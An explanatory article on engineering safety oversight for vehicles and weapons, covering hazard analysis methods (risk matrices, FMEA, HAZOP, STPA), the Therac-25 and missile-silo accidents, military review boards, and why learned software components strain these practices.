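# Engineering oversight of safety-critical AI: design meetings, review boards and the engineering ethic in weapons and vehicles

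## What engineering oversight is and why learned software strains it

Engineering oversight is how organisations that build dangerous machines look for their own mistakes, before and after a machine goes into use. Its four most important parts are meetings at which engineers search a design for ways it could hurt people, boards outside the project that can withhold approval, people who supervise the machine while it runs, and each engineer's professional duty to put public safety first. These practices were developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had written down in advance. Driverless cars and some weapons depend partly on software that learns its behaviour from data, and such software strains all four practices.

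### Hazard, accident and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, accidents and risks, which are much the same thing in ordinary speech. An accident (American military documents use "mishap") is an unplanned event that causes harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to death, injury or serious damage if circumstances are unfavourable. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that travels too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. On an empty street, the robot could stay in that hazardous state for hours without causing an accident.

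The distinction is useful because designers control only part of what leads to an accident. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts the definition of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, in which a hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident under a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. For example, a car's designer can't decide whether a child runs out from between parked cars, but does decide how fast the car passes them.

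The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for American weapons programmes also known as MIL-STD-882E, bases the level of risk on how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. It has four grades of severity and six of probability. An accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more is graded Catastrophic. A probability grade of Remote means that an accident is unlikely but possible in the life of a single item.

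Take a car with a pedestrian detector, a piece of software that receives camera images and marks the people in them. One hazard is that the car is moving at town speed towards a person whom the detector has not marked. Suppose its engineers judge a resulting collision to be Remote:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
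| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious (the unmarked pedestrian) | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The sixth grade of probability, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is gone. If the engineers had judged the same collision Occasional, which for a whole fleet means that it will happen several times, the level would rise to High. Nobody is likely to dispute the severity column, since a car at town speed can kill, so the argument is about the probability row, which depends heavily on how often the detector fails. The standard gives preference to measured frequencies, but where none exist it permits engineers to choose a row from the verbal descriptions alone.

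Engineers then work down a ranked list of remedies. The best is a design that removes the hazard. The next best are design changes that make the accident less likely or less severe, followed by devices that interrupt it, and then warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and an instruction to "watch the road" belongs in this group. The Department of Defense advises against relying on this last group alone for hazards that could kill or maim.

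### Where system safety came from

The matrix belongs to system safety, the discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, including its software, its operators and the organisation that runs it. System safety developed in American military aviation and missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s, as a reaction against a method called fly-fix-fly. Under that method, investigators worked out the cause of each crash, engineers changed the design to prevent a repeat, and the lesson eventually became part of codes and standards.

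*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) credits fly-fix-fly with part of the success of commercial aviation, where designs change slowly and lessons from past accidents usually still apply. It worked far less well for the US Air Force, which lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 deaths. The Air Force blamed pilots for most of the accidents, but many flight engineers in industry argued that safety had to be designed into an aircraft, just as performance and structural strength were.

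Accidents with ballistic missiles could not be blamed on pilots. On the early Atlas and Titan programmes, each designer was responsible for the safety of his own part, and no one had the specific job of checking how the parts would behave together. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during testing. One silo was lost because of a flaw in the design of its elevator. The designers had sized the counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing, and had not considered that the crew would have to lower it again after an exercise. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism failed with five feet left to descend.

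Correcting the faults that investigators found would have cost so much that the government retired the whole weapon system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. Fly-fix-fly was also unacceptable for nuclear weapons because it relied on accidents to reveal faults, and nobody could accept even one such accident. The Air Force issued a system safety specification in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal safety programme. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to all development contracts in 1966 and published the first edition of its standard in 1969. NASA, the US space agency, built a similar programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

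The 2012 edition of the military standard was still in use in 2023, when the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* amended it. According to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, from the defence procurement guide AcqNotes, programmes must assess artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons under the standard. But slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a new edition.

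### Verification and validation

The silo elevator did the job its designers had set for it, but they had set the wrong job. Engineers use verification to check whether a product meets its written specification, and validation to check whether a product built to that specification is the one its users need. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases the two checks as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Verification tests usually take place under controlled conditions, against a list of requirements. In validation, typical users try the product in realistic conditions, which might have led someone to ask what happens on a day when nobody fires the missile.

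A system can pass every verification test and still have an accident. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) describes the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe in which each component worked as specified. The fault lay in the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines. Leveson argues that in most software-related accidents the software operates exactly as its designers intended, so making it follow its requirements more faithfully does little for safety.

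### Four safeguards and the errors they catch

The first check on a project is the design review, a scheduled meeting at which engineers examine a design against its requirements and hazards before work proceeds. It is well suited to catching wrong specifications and mismatches between parts. Most of its value comes from its timing because, according to Leveson, the team makes 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety in the early stages, while settling the concept, the requirements and the overall structure. Resolving a question about the elevator at that point would have taken an afternoon and some redrawing.

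Later the project must satisfy a review board, a standing body outside the project that examines the safety evidence and can grant approval, attach conditions to it or withhold it. The board guards against errors of judgement, since a team that is behind schedule tends to read weak evidence generously. Some early missile launches failed because managers under schedule pressure went ahead despite contrary indications. The Department of Defense requires an authority of the proper rank to accept each known risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. A board may also check the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software has undergone, or ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

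Some errors appear only on the road or in the field, in situations no one at the meetings imagined. Human oversight is meant to deal with these errors by having a person who can understand, correct or stop the machine while it is in use. This depends on that person watching. In the 2016 crash of a Tesla in Florida, which Dobbe recounts, the car's driving system could not identify a truck crossing its path, and neither the system nor the driver braked. Federal investigators found that the design had allowed the driver to rely on the system too much.

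The engineer's own duty applies from the first day of a project, but it matters most when everything else has failed. It is meant for errors that somebody already knows about. During a test in another Atlas silo, the oxygen concentration rose so high that a catastrophe looked imminent, and the safety engineer advised stopping. The managers continued the test, and a fire destroyed the missile and badly damaged the silo.

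### What is different about a learned component

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that engineers wrote. To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect many street images, and people label the pedestrians in them. A training algorithm then adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce the loss, a score that measures how far the network's output differs from the labels. The developers stop training when the loss is low enough.

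A learned pedestrian detector has no complete written specification. An engineer can require that a brake reach full pressure within a set time, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, allowing for wheelchairs, umbrellas, people carrying ladders and people half hidden by a bus. Labelled images have to stand in for the definition. Engineers can still require that the whole car stop for people in the road, but a reviewer cannot trace that requirement step by step down to the detector's parameters. Verifying the detector therefore amounts largely to measuring its error rate on images that the developers kept out of training.

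Those error rates are high by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, whereas the methods behind current safety standards allow critical subsystems to reach failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet scores single photographs, while a car's camera records the same pedestrian many times in a few seconds, and a miss in one frame need not mean a collision. But successive frames resemble one another, so a detector that misses a person once may well miss them repeatedly. Even with a generous allowance for the difference in units, the gap is very large, and the National Academies judge it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

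Any measured rate also holds only for images like those in the test. A learned component can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and "unlike" is hard to define. An image has so many pixel values that every new image is far from every old one, and developers often train on pictures collected for another purpose, with no clear boundary to what they include. Present methods also have difficulty detecting that an input falls outside the training data, so the component may return a confident-looking answer for a kind of scene absent from its training. The difference can even be one that people cannot see. Researchers made such a change to a photograph of a school bus, and a network then classified it as an ostrich.

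Retraining also strains oversight. NASA carries out its verification programme once per design, however many units it builds, provided the design does not change. Developers of a pedestrian detector have good reason to change it, because the obvious response to a missed pedestrian is to add similar images to the data and train again. Training can shift parameters throughout the network, so an update meant for cyclists at night might also alter the results for pedestrians at noon. A reviewer can read the changed lines of hand-written software and trace what depends on them, but a list of changed parameters is close to unreadable. Many retrainings may do no harm, but developers must test again to find out, and the rule of verifying once per design does not specify how much testing they need.

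This affects each safeguard differently. Engineers at a design meeting can discuss which images went into the training set and what the car should do when the detector is wrong, but they have no written recognition rules to check for omissions. A review board receives a test score and has to decide whether the city's streets resemble the test images and whether its March approval covers the April version. The driver may get no warning that a scene is unlike the network's training data, and what she has learned about the network's weak spots can go out of date overnight. The engineer who had doubts in the missile silo could point to the oxygen level, but an engineer with doubts about a detector may have only a few odd misses to point to, while the average looks fine.

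System safety offers a response to these problems. *Safety* recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system so that its mistakes do not become accidents. The chapter borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. For the car, the equivalent might be a lower speed wherever visibility is limited, or a separate radar that can apply the brakes independently of the detector.

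This advice is sound, but it does not remove the difficulty. A second sensor helps most when it fails on different occasions from the first, and engineers have to show that it does. Leveson explains that the very low accident probabilities calculated for nuclear power assume that separate barriers fail independently because they work on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption. Two networks trained on data from the same streets could easily fail in the same situations. It is still disputed whether the older practices can work for learned software. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning, while cars that depend on it are already on public roads.

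## Design meetings: how engineers search for hazards

Engineers start looking for hazards on paper, long before there is a machine to test. In analysis sessions, a small group works through the design and lists what could go wrong. In design reviews, a larger group decides whether the design and the list are good enough for the project to continue.

### What happens in a design review

Most large projects hold at least a preliminary design review and a critical design review. The preliminary review comes once the team has settled the requirements and the overall structure. At this stage, a driverless car team can ask whether the car needs radar as well as a camera, because adding radar still costs little. The critical review comes when the detailed design is nearly complete, just before the project pays to build it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes,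 checks whether at least 90 per cent of a weapon's engineering drawings are ready by then.

Each review has entry and exit criteria. The entry criteria list the work the team must finish before the meeting, such as an up-to-date hazard analysis that the reviewers have had time to read. If the team has not met them, the chair should postpone the meeting. This is hard when people have already flown in and the contract sets the date, but reviewers who are missing documents can examine only part of the design. The exit criteria list what must be true before the project moves on, for example that every hazard graded High has a planned control.

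Designers present their work to test engineers, safety engineers, maintenance staff, the customer and, ideally, some future users. The chair often comes from outside the design team. American rules for medical devices long required at least one reviewer with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. Device makers also had to document these reviews in a design history file, along with an up-to-date hazard analysis, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). The paper also advises against yes-or-no checklists, which encourage box-ticking, and suggests asking designers to describe how they assessed a risk.

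The central document is the hazard log, a running list of the hazards people have identified and what the team has done about each one. An entry for the undetected pedestrian might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Car moving at town speed towards a person whom the detector has not marked |
| Possible accident | Collision that kills the pedestrian |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic and Occasional: High |
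| Planned control | Separate radar that can apply the brakes without the detector |
| Target risk | Catastrophic and Remote: Serious |
| Action item | Show on a test track that the radar stops the car for a person half hidden by a van |
| Owner and deadline | Head of braking, before the critical design review |
| Status | Open |

An action item is a task that the meeting gives to a named person with a deadline. Before the chair closes this one, the head of braking must submit the track results, and a safety engineer must check that the tests included a half-hidden person at town speed. A note that the team will add a radar is not enough. The hazard stays in the log with the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk, so that review boards can check it later. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, recommend also recording the reasons for design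 decisions, so that nobody later undoes a safeguard without knowing what it was for.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to fill the log. The team lists the parts of the machine and asks how each one could fail, what could cause the failure and how it would affect everything else. A car's speed sensor, for instance, might send no signal or freeze at its last reading. Software can easily detect a missing signal. A frozen reading is more dangerous because the software would go on calculating braking distances from the wrong speed.

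Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number and work on the highest numbers first. Suppose a rare failure that can kill scores 9, 2 and 5, and a frequent failure that causes bruises scores 3, 6 and 5:

9 × 2 × 5 = 90

3 × 6 × 5 = 90

The team would treat the two as equally urgent. That would be a mistake because the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A 9 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. If the team relabeled severity 3 as 3.5, the grades would stay in the same order, but the bruising failure would rise to 105 and overtake the fatal one. If both failures turned out to be one grade more severe, the fatal one would rise to 100 and the bruising one to 120.

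Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, so different dangers often get the same result. The American and German car industries dropped the multiplication from their joint FMEA handbook in 2019 and replaced it with a table that gives severity the most weight. The military risk matrix avoids the problem in a similar way, because the level in each cell was set by judgement.

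FMEA also takes failures one at a time. To study combinations, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts from an accident or hazard and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate means several things must go wrong together, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. *Safety* suggests alternating between the two methods, using FMEA to discover a hazard and a fault tree to look for other ways it could arise. Both methods are weaker on accidents like the loss of Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as specified.

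### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. The team picks one property of the process, such as the flow in a pipe, and agrees on what it should be. The leader then goes through a list of guide words, each suggesting a way the property could deviate, rather than asking how a part might break. For every plausible deviation, a recorder notes the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed.

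The method also works for data. Here the guide words are applied to the list of pedestrians that a detector sends to a car's braking software:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The list is empty although someone is in the road | The car does not brake |
| More | The list includes people who are not there | The car brakes hard and the van behind hits it |
| Less | The list has one person from a group of four | The car steers round one and into the others |
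| As well as | The list includes a person and her reflection in a shop window | The car swerves away from the reflection |
| Part of | The list gives a position but no direction of travel | The software assumes that the person is standing still |
| Reverse | The direction of travel is the wrong way round | The car moves into the person's path |
| Other than | The label for a child on a scooter is "cyclist" | The software predicts the wrong movement |
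| Late | The list arrives half a second after the image | At 50 km/h the car has already gone about 7 metres |

The people in the meeting can fill in this table without understanding how the detector works internally, which is an advantage when the detector is a neural network. The consequences also depend on the rest of the car, which they can change. But HAZOP doesn't help them find out which streets or weather will make the detector return an empty list.

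### STPA and the sentry that loses its data link

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, grew out of Leveson's work at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or a computer gives an unsafe command or does not give a necessary one.

In an invented example, a gun on a fixed mount guards the fence of an ammunition depot. A camera and a learned classifier pick out people who approach, and an operator two kilometres away watches the video and decides whether to authorise firing. A radio link carries the video to her and her commands to the gun. The analysts want to know what happens when the link fails, including when it fails in only one direction.

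The engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, which here are the death of someone who is not attacking and the capture of the depot. Then they identify hazards that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the gun can fire at a person whom the operator has not confirmed as an attacker, or no longer regards as one.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and the information they get back. The operator sends "authorise" and "cease fire" to the gun's computer, which controls the aim and the trigger. The computer returns video and the status of the gun. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the current situation. The operator's is in her head, while the computer's is a few stored values, including one for whether it has authority to fire.

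The analysts then check each command against four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example with a failed link |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command causes the hazard | The operator does not send "cease fire" when a man drops his weapon, because her video has frozen |
| Giving a command causes the hazard | She authorises firing from a frozen picture, and a depot guard is now standing where the attacker was |
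| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Her "cease fire" waits in a queue and reaches the gun after the shots |
| Stopping a command too soon or applying it too long | Authority to fire at one attacker is still in force after the link drops, and the gun uses it on the next person |

The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. In the bottom row, the gun's computer does just what its programmers intended. It has received an authorisation and no "cease fire", so it carries on. An FMEA of the radio would have listed loss of signal, but the team might easily have recorded only loss of video as the effect.

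The analysts can now write requirements. Each authorisation should cover one target and expire after a few seconds unless the operator renews it. The screen should show clearly when the video is out of date. If commands arrive late, the computer should discard an "authorise" but still obey a "cease fire". The Department of Defense has a similar rule for autonomous weapons. A system that cannot stay within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. When the link is down, the system cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

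Under these requirements, an attacker with a radio jammer can switch off the gun, which makes the capture of the depot more likely. STPA exposes this conflict while the team can still add a buried cable or a guard post. It doesn't produce probabilities, show which loss matters more, or reduce the uncertainty about the classifier's accuracy.

### Therac-25: the right question and a bad assumption

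The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had carried out a formal safety analysis in March 1983, more than two years before the first overdose.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, and a metal filter on a turntable spread and weakened the beam before it reached the patient. If the beam came on at X-ray strength while the filter was out of the way, the patient received a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

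The 1983 analysis was a fault tree. Leveson's *Medical Devices* lists its assumptions: that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, that the analysis could leave out any that remained, and that computer errors came from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL's report justified neither number. A reviewer glancing at the diagram would have thought that the team had dealt with the computer, when the numbers apparently covered only its hardware.

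In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then quickly corrected it. The machine started, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a message that the hospital's manuals did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. An AECL engineer who came to investigate reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The patient died five months after the treatment. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in a small area, instead of the prescribed 180.

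The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks protected patients. The Therac-25 failure differed in kind from that of the missile silo elevator, where nobody had asked about lowering a fuelled missile. AECL's analysts did ask what would happen if the computer selected the wrong mode, but they then assumed away the most likely cause. No choice of method would have helped while nobody challenged that assumption.

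After the accidents, AECL repeated the analysis, this time assuming a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours for every kind of software event. The earlier figures were probabilities with no time period, so they are not strictly comparable with an hourly rate, but a jump of several powers of ten shows that neither estimate had much evidence behind it. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a commentary on the second study, compares using a single rate to assuming that every possible failure of a car is equally likely.

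AECL handled another part of the second study better. An outside consultant read the code that controlled the beam's energy and scanning and found no path that would make it malfunction. But the code was complex and time was short, so the inspection could not establish high confidence in it, and AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner had seen that when AECL instead corrected each software fault as it came to light, the machine remained unsafe. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those as well.

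### How much the analysts miss

One test of whether these methods are thorough is whether two competent teams examining the same system produce similar lists. *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) applied this test to FMEA in British hospitals by comparing separate groups that had analysed the same process. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, the groups did not reach similar conclusions about what could fail or how severe the failures would be.

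In their 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues compared the lists from two hospital teams with three years of incident reports. Both teams had examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and both had mapped the main steps correctly. But nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. A senior doctor who later read the results noticed that the teams had also left out checking for allergies.

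Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and hospital staff don't report everything that goes wrong. The study also can't show how many of the dangers on the teams' lists were real but had not yet caused an incident. Still, people who knew the process well overlooked its most ordinary failure, which is worrying. The researchers conclude that teams need sources of information besides their own experience. Incident records are an obvious one. If separate teams find different hazards, a project with a dangerous machine could also pay for two teams and combine their lists.

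A meeting can also find nothing because it was never capable of finding anything. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call a safety activity probatively blind when it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The activity must have taken place, people must have intended or believed that it would provide new information, and the organisation's beliefs about safety must not have changed afterwards. A project that skips its hazard analysis may therefore be negligent, but it is not probatively blind. The term applies to a particular meeting or study rather than to a method such as FMEA, because one team may use a method well and another badly.

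The first Therac-25 fault tree fits this description. The analysts had excluded software errors in advance, so no amount of work on the tree could have revealed one, but the result still looked like evidence of safety. Rae and Alexander point to the same pattern at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when the agency put great effort into managing safety issues but was very reluctant to believe it had real safety problems.

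The idea is harder to apply before an accident. If a review changes nobody's mind, the review may be blind or the design may be good, and the minutes could look the same either way. Rae and Alexander studied four major accidents in hindsight, so their work can't show how common the problem is in projects that ended well. But the definition does suggest that the chair can ask before a review what result would make the team change the design. If nobody can name one, the meeting is unlikely to be worth holding.

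### When the part under review is learned

Engineers can apply all three methods to a learned component. An FMEA team can enter "misses a pedestrian" as a failure mode, and *Safety* recommends asking of every model how its predictions may be wrong and what hazards would follow. The column for causes is much harder to fill in. One image classifier, for example, distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Other failures come from gaps in the training data, because, as the National Academies point out, nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs.

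ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or software that departs from its specification. But a detector can miss a wheelchair user in low sun even when its sensors work and its software meets the specification. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and titled "Safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

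Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet road, that turn a weakness in the system into a hazard. They classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown to the team. The team deals with known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. It looks for unknown ones through simulation, test driving and analysis such as STPA. Someone must eventually decide that the team has searched enough, which is difficult because nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown.

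Under ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers should derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, and engineers should design and check the training and test data. At a review of the pedestrian detector, engineers could therefore ask how many night-time images of wheelchair users the data must contain, who labelled them and how many labels are wrong. The specification sets no universal pass mark, so the developers still have to justify their own error rate.

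Restricting where the car may drive is also complicated, because a car meant only for clear weather needs some way to recognise fog. If it relies on another learned component for that, the National Academies warn, that component will make mistakes too. They suggest designing the car to allow for its own uncertainty. If it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera more time and a better view. Reviewers can examine and test that rule without knowing what the object will be.

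AI now also writes some of the ordinary code that engineers review. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed an instruction on such code on 31 August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It took effect on 8 September under the name of the Department of War (DoW), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. The DoW (2026) requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Reviewers must treat the code as unverified and look for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety implications, and projects must record the models and important datasets involved.

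How the approval rule applies to a retrained pedestrian detector or sentry classifier is less clear, because the rule belongs to a passage about AI-assisted software development, and retraining produces new parameters instead of code that a person could read. Under a separate rule, which is easier to apply, the department must set measurable benchmarks for each capability that uses AI, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. But benchmarks cover only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, and engineers do a hazard analysis to find the others.

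Under the same instruction, software teams are to treat testing and compliance checks as "continuous activities, not final gates". Frequent automated tests suit software that changes every week, and they would catch many faults sooner than an occasional meeting. But they can't replace the discussion in which someone asks what the gun will do when the radio fails. A software manager at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, said in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* that teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. If his figure is right, the human reviewers are doing more than rubber-stamping, though it doesn't show how many faults remain in the code they accept.

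## Independent review boards: what makes a reviewer able to say no

At the end of a design review, the project team often decides whether its own answers are good enough. An independent board takes at least part of that decision away from the team. How much depends on who the members work for, who pays for their time, what they can see and what happens when they object.

### The parts of independence

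IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software and systems, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means the reviewers did not help build the system and that they form their own understanding of it. Managerial independence means they report to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and can send their findings to senior managers without the project team's permission. Financial independence means someone outside the project controls their budget, so the project team can't end an awkward review by cutting its funding.

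A reviewer can be independent in one way but not in another. A retired engineer whom the project hires as a consultant may never have worked on the design, but she knows the project will decide whether to hire her again. A government inspector has a secure salary and a separate boss, but if he doesn't understand neural networks, he has to rely on the developers' account of theirs.

Boards also differ in what their objections can do. If a board has the power to approve, work stops until it signs. An advisory board gives its opinion to an official who may go ahead anyway. Other boards can't stop a project, but their objection forces a more senior official to accept the risk in writing. American weapon safety boards largely work this way.

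### The Navy's board and the carrier fires

In October 1966 a magnesium flare ignited aboard the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany. A sailor threw it back into the flare locker instead of overboard, and the fire killed 44 people. The following July a rocket accidentally fired from an aircraft on the deck of USS Forrestal and set fuel alight. A 1,000-pound bomb exploded 90 seconds later, and 134 people died. Soto, a Navy fuze engineer who described both fires in slides for a 2011 conference, notes that two teams had each bypassed a different safety device on the Forrestal rocket, thinking the other device would still give protection.

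After these fires the Navy set up the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, in 1967 or 1968 depending on the account. Even with the board in place, exhaust from an engine starter heated a pod of rockets on USS Enterprise in January 1969, and the explosions and fire killed another 28 people.

The board belongs to the Navy's ordnance safety office rather than to the offices that develop the weapons. Since the late 1980s it has had specialist panels, including one for software and one for fuzes, the devices that set off an explosive. A project team sends the fuze panel its evidence 21 days before a formal review. The panel then questions the team for up to six hours and discusses the answers in private for at least two more. It presents draft findings the same day, but they become final only when the full board accepts them. Teams can also ask for an informal meeting, which produces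 no findings or minutes and cannot close an earlier finding.

Most panel members are government employees from the Navy's own laboratories. Of the 14 people on the fuze panel in Soto's slides, only one worked for the safety office. The others worked at places that design fuzes, so they knew how to design them but might also have been judging colleagues.

The fuze panel can find that a design complies with a requirement, complies with its intent, or doesn't comply. One requirement sets how far a weapon must travel before it arms. If it exploded at the shortest permitted distance, the chance of hitting the aircraft or ship that launched it should be below 1 in 10,000. A project that exceeds this limit can still continue, but it must work out the risk, consider ways to reduce it, and get an official of the right rank to accept the remaining risk.

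### What the board gets to read

The board's main evidence is the safety data package, a detailed study that the project writes about its own weapon. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) sets out the contents. The package describes the weapon as it will be produced and each step it goes through from storage to target. It also contains the hazard analyses, a count of hazards by level of risk, any signed risk acceptances and a list of requirements that the weapon fails to meet.

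Test results must include anomalies. The guide gives a sample entry for an imaginary missile tested in a fuel fire. One rocket motor ruptured and stayed in the fire pit, while the other took off and landed 1,000 feet away. A board told only that the missile had "completed fire testing" would not know that a fire could launch a motor.

The guide devotes less space to software. It calls for a brief description of what the software does, its version number, and any open findings from the software reviewers, who receive a separate package. It does not call for the data used to train a learned component. That omission is understandable in a guide from 2014, but a board that wanted to know which people and places were missing from the training images would have to think to ask.

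The project's manager should also agree to the package before it goes to the board. This is a reasonable check on accuracy, but it means the reviewers start from a description of the weapon prepared by the people who want approval. To find something the project team has overlooked, the reviewers need to request more data or recognise a gap from experience.

### When several services will use a weapon

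A weapon that is safe in an Army depot may not be safe on a ship, with its radar, cramped magazines and salt water. If two or more services will use a weapon, their boards review it together, under procedures in the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014). The project submits its package at least 45 days before the review and normally has two hours to present it. The Navy, Army and Air Force boards then sign one set of findings, which must record any position that only one board holds.

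The services must complete this review before they field the weapon. They need another review when a change could affect its safety, and the manual includes software updates among such changes. The new review may be limited to the changed parts and anything whose safety they affect, but the boards must consider the consequences for the whole weapon. According to Hall's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), autonomous weapons go through the same joint process if the services could use them in joint operations. Some also need senior review, a separate approval by top defence officials.

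If the boards and the project cannot resolve a finding, the boards' chairs discuss it. If the chairs cannot settle it, each describes the risk and any limits on how their service could use the weapon. The programme manager then takes the dispute to officials in the services' acquisition organisations, who may accept the risk even if the boards still object. Any restrictions are recorded, and the boards receive copies.

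The programme manager also pays for the reviewers' labour and travel, which weakens their financial independence. This matters less than it would if the review were optional, because the manager cannot field the weapon without funding the review. But the manager still has some influence over how many hours the reviewers spend and whether they can afford their own analysis.

### How much checking software needs

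For software, the boards need to know whether the project has done enough analysis and testing. The risk matrix for hardware is little help, because nobody has reliable failure statistics for a piece of software written for one weapon. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense standard introduced earlier, engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The result is an index from 1 to 5, with 1 requiring the most work:

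| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no person or device can reliably step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
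| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour. If the project leaves the required work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk at the level shown below. The programme manager then has to choose between paying for the work and asking someone to accept the risk. The standard leaves it to the department's acquisition instructions to name the officials who may accept each level:

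| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is incomplete | Who may accept that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium | The programme manager |
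| 4 | Test safety | Low | The programme manager |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that it has no effect on safety | None | Nobody needs to |

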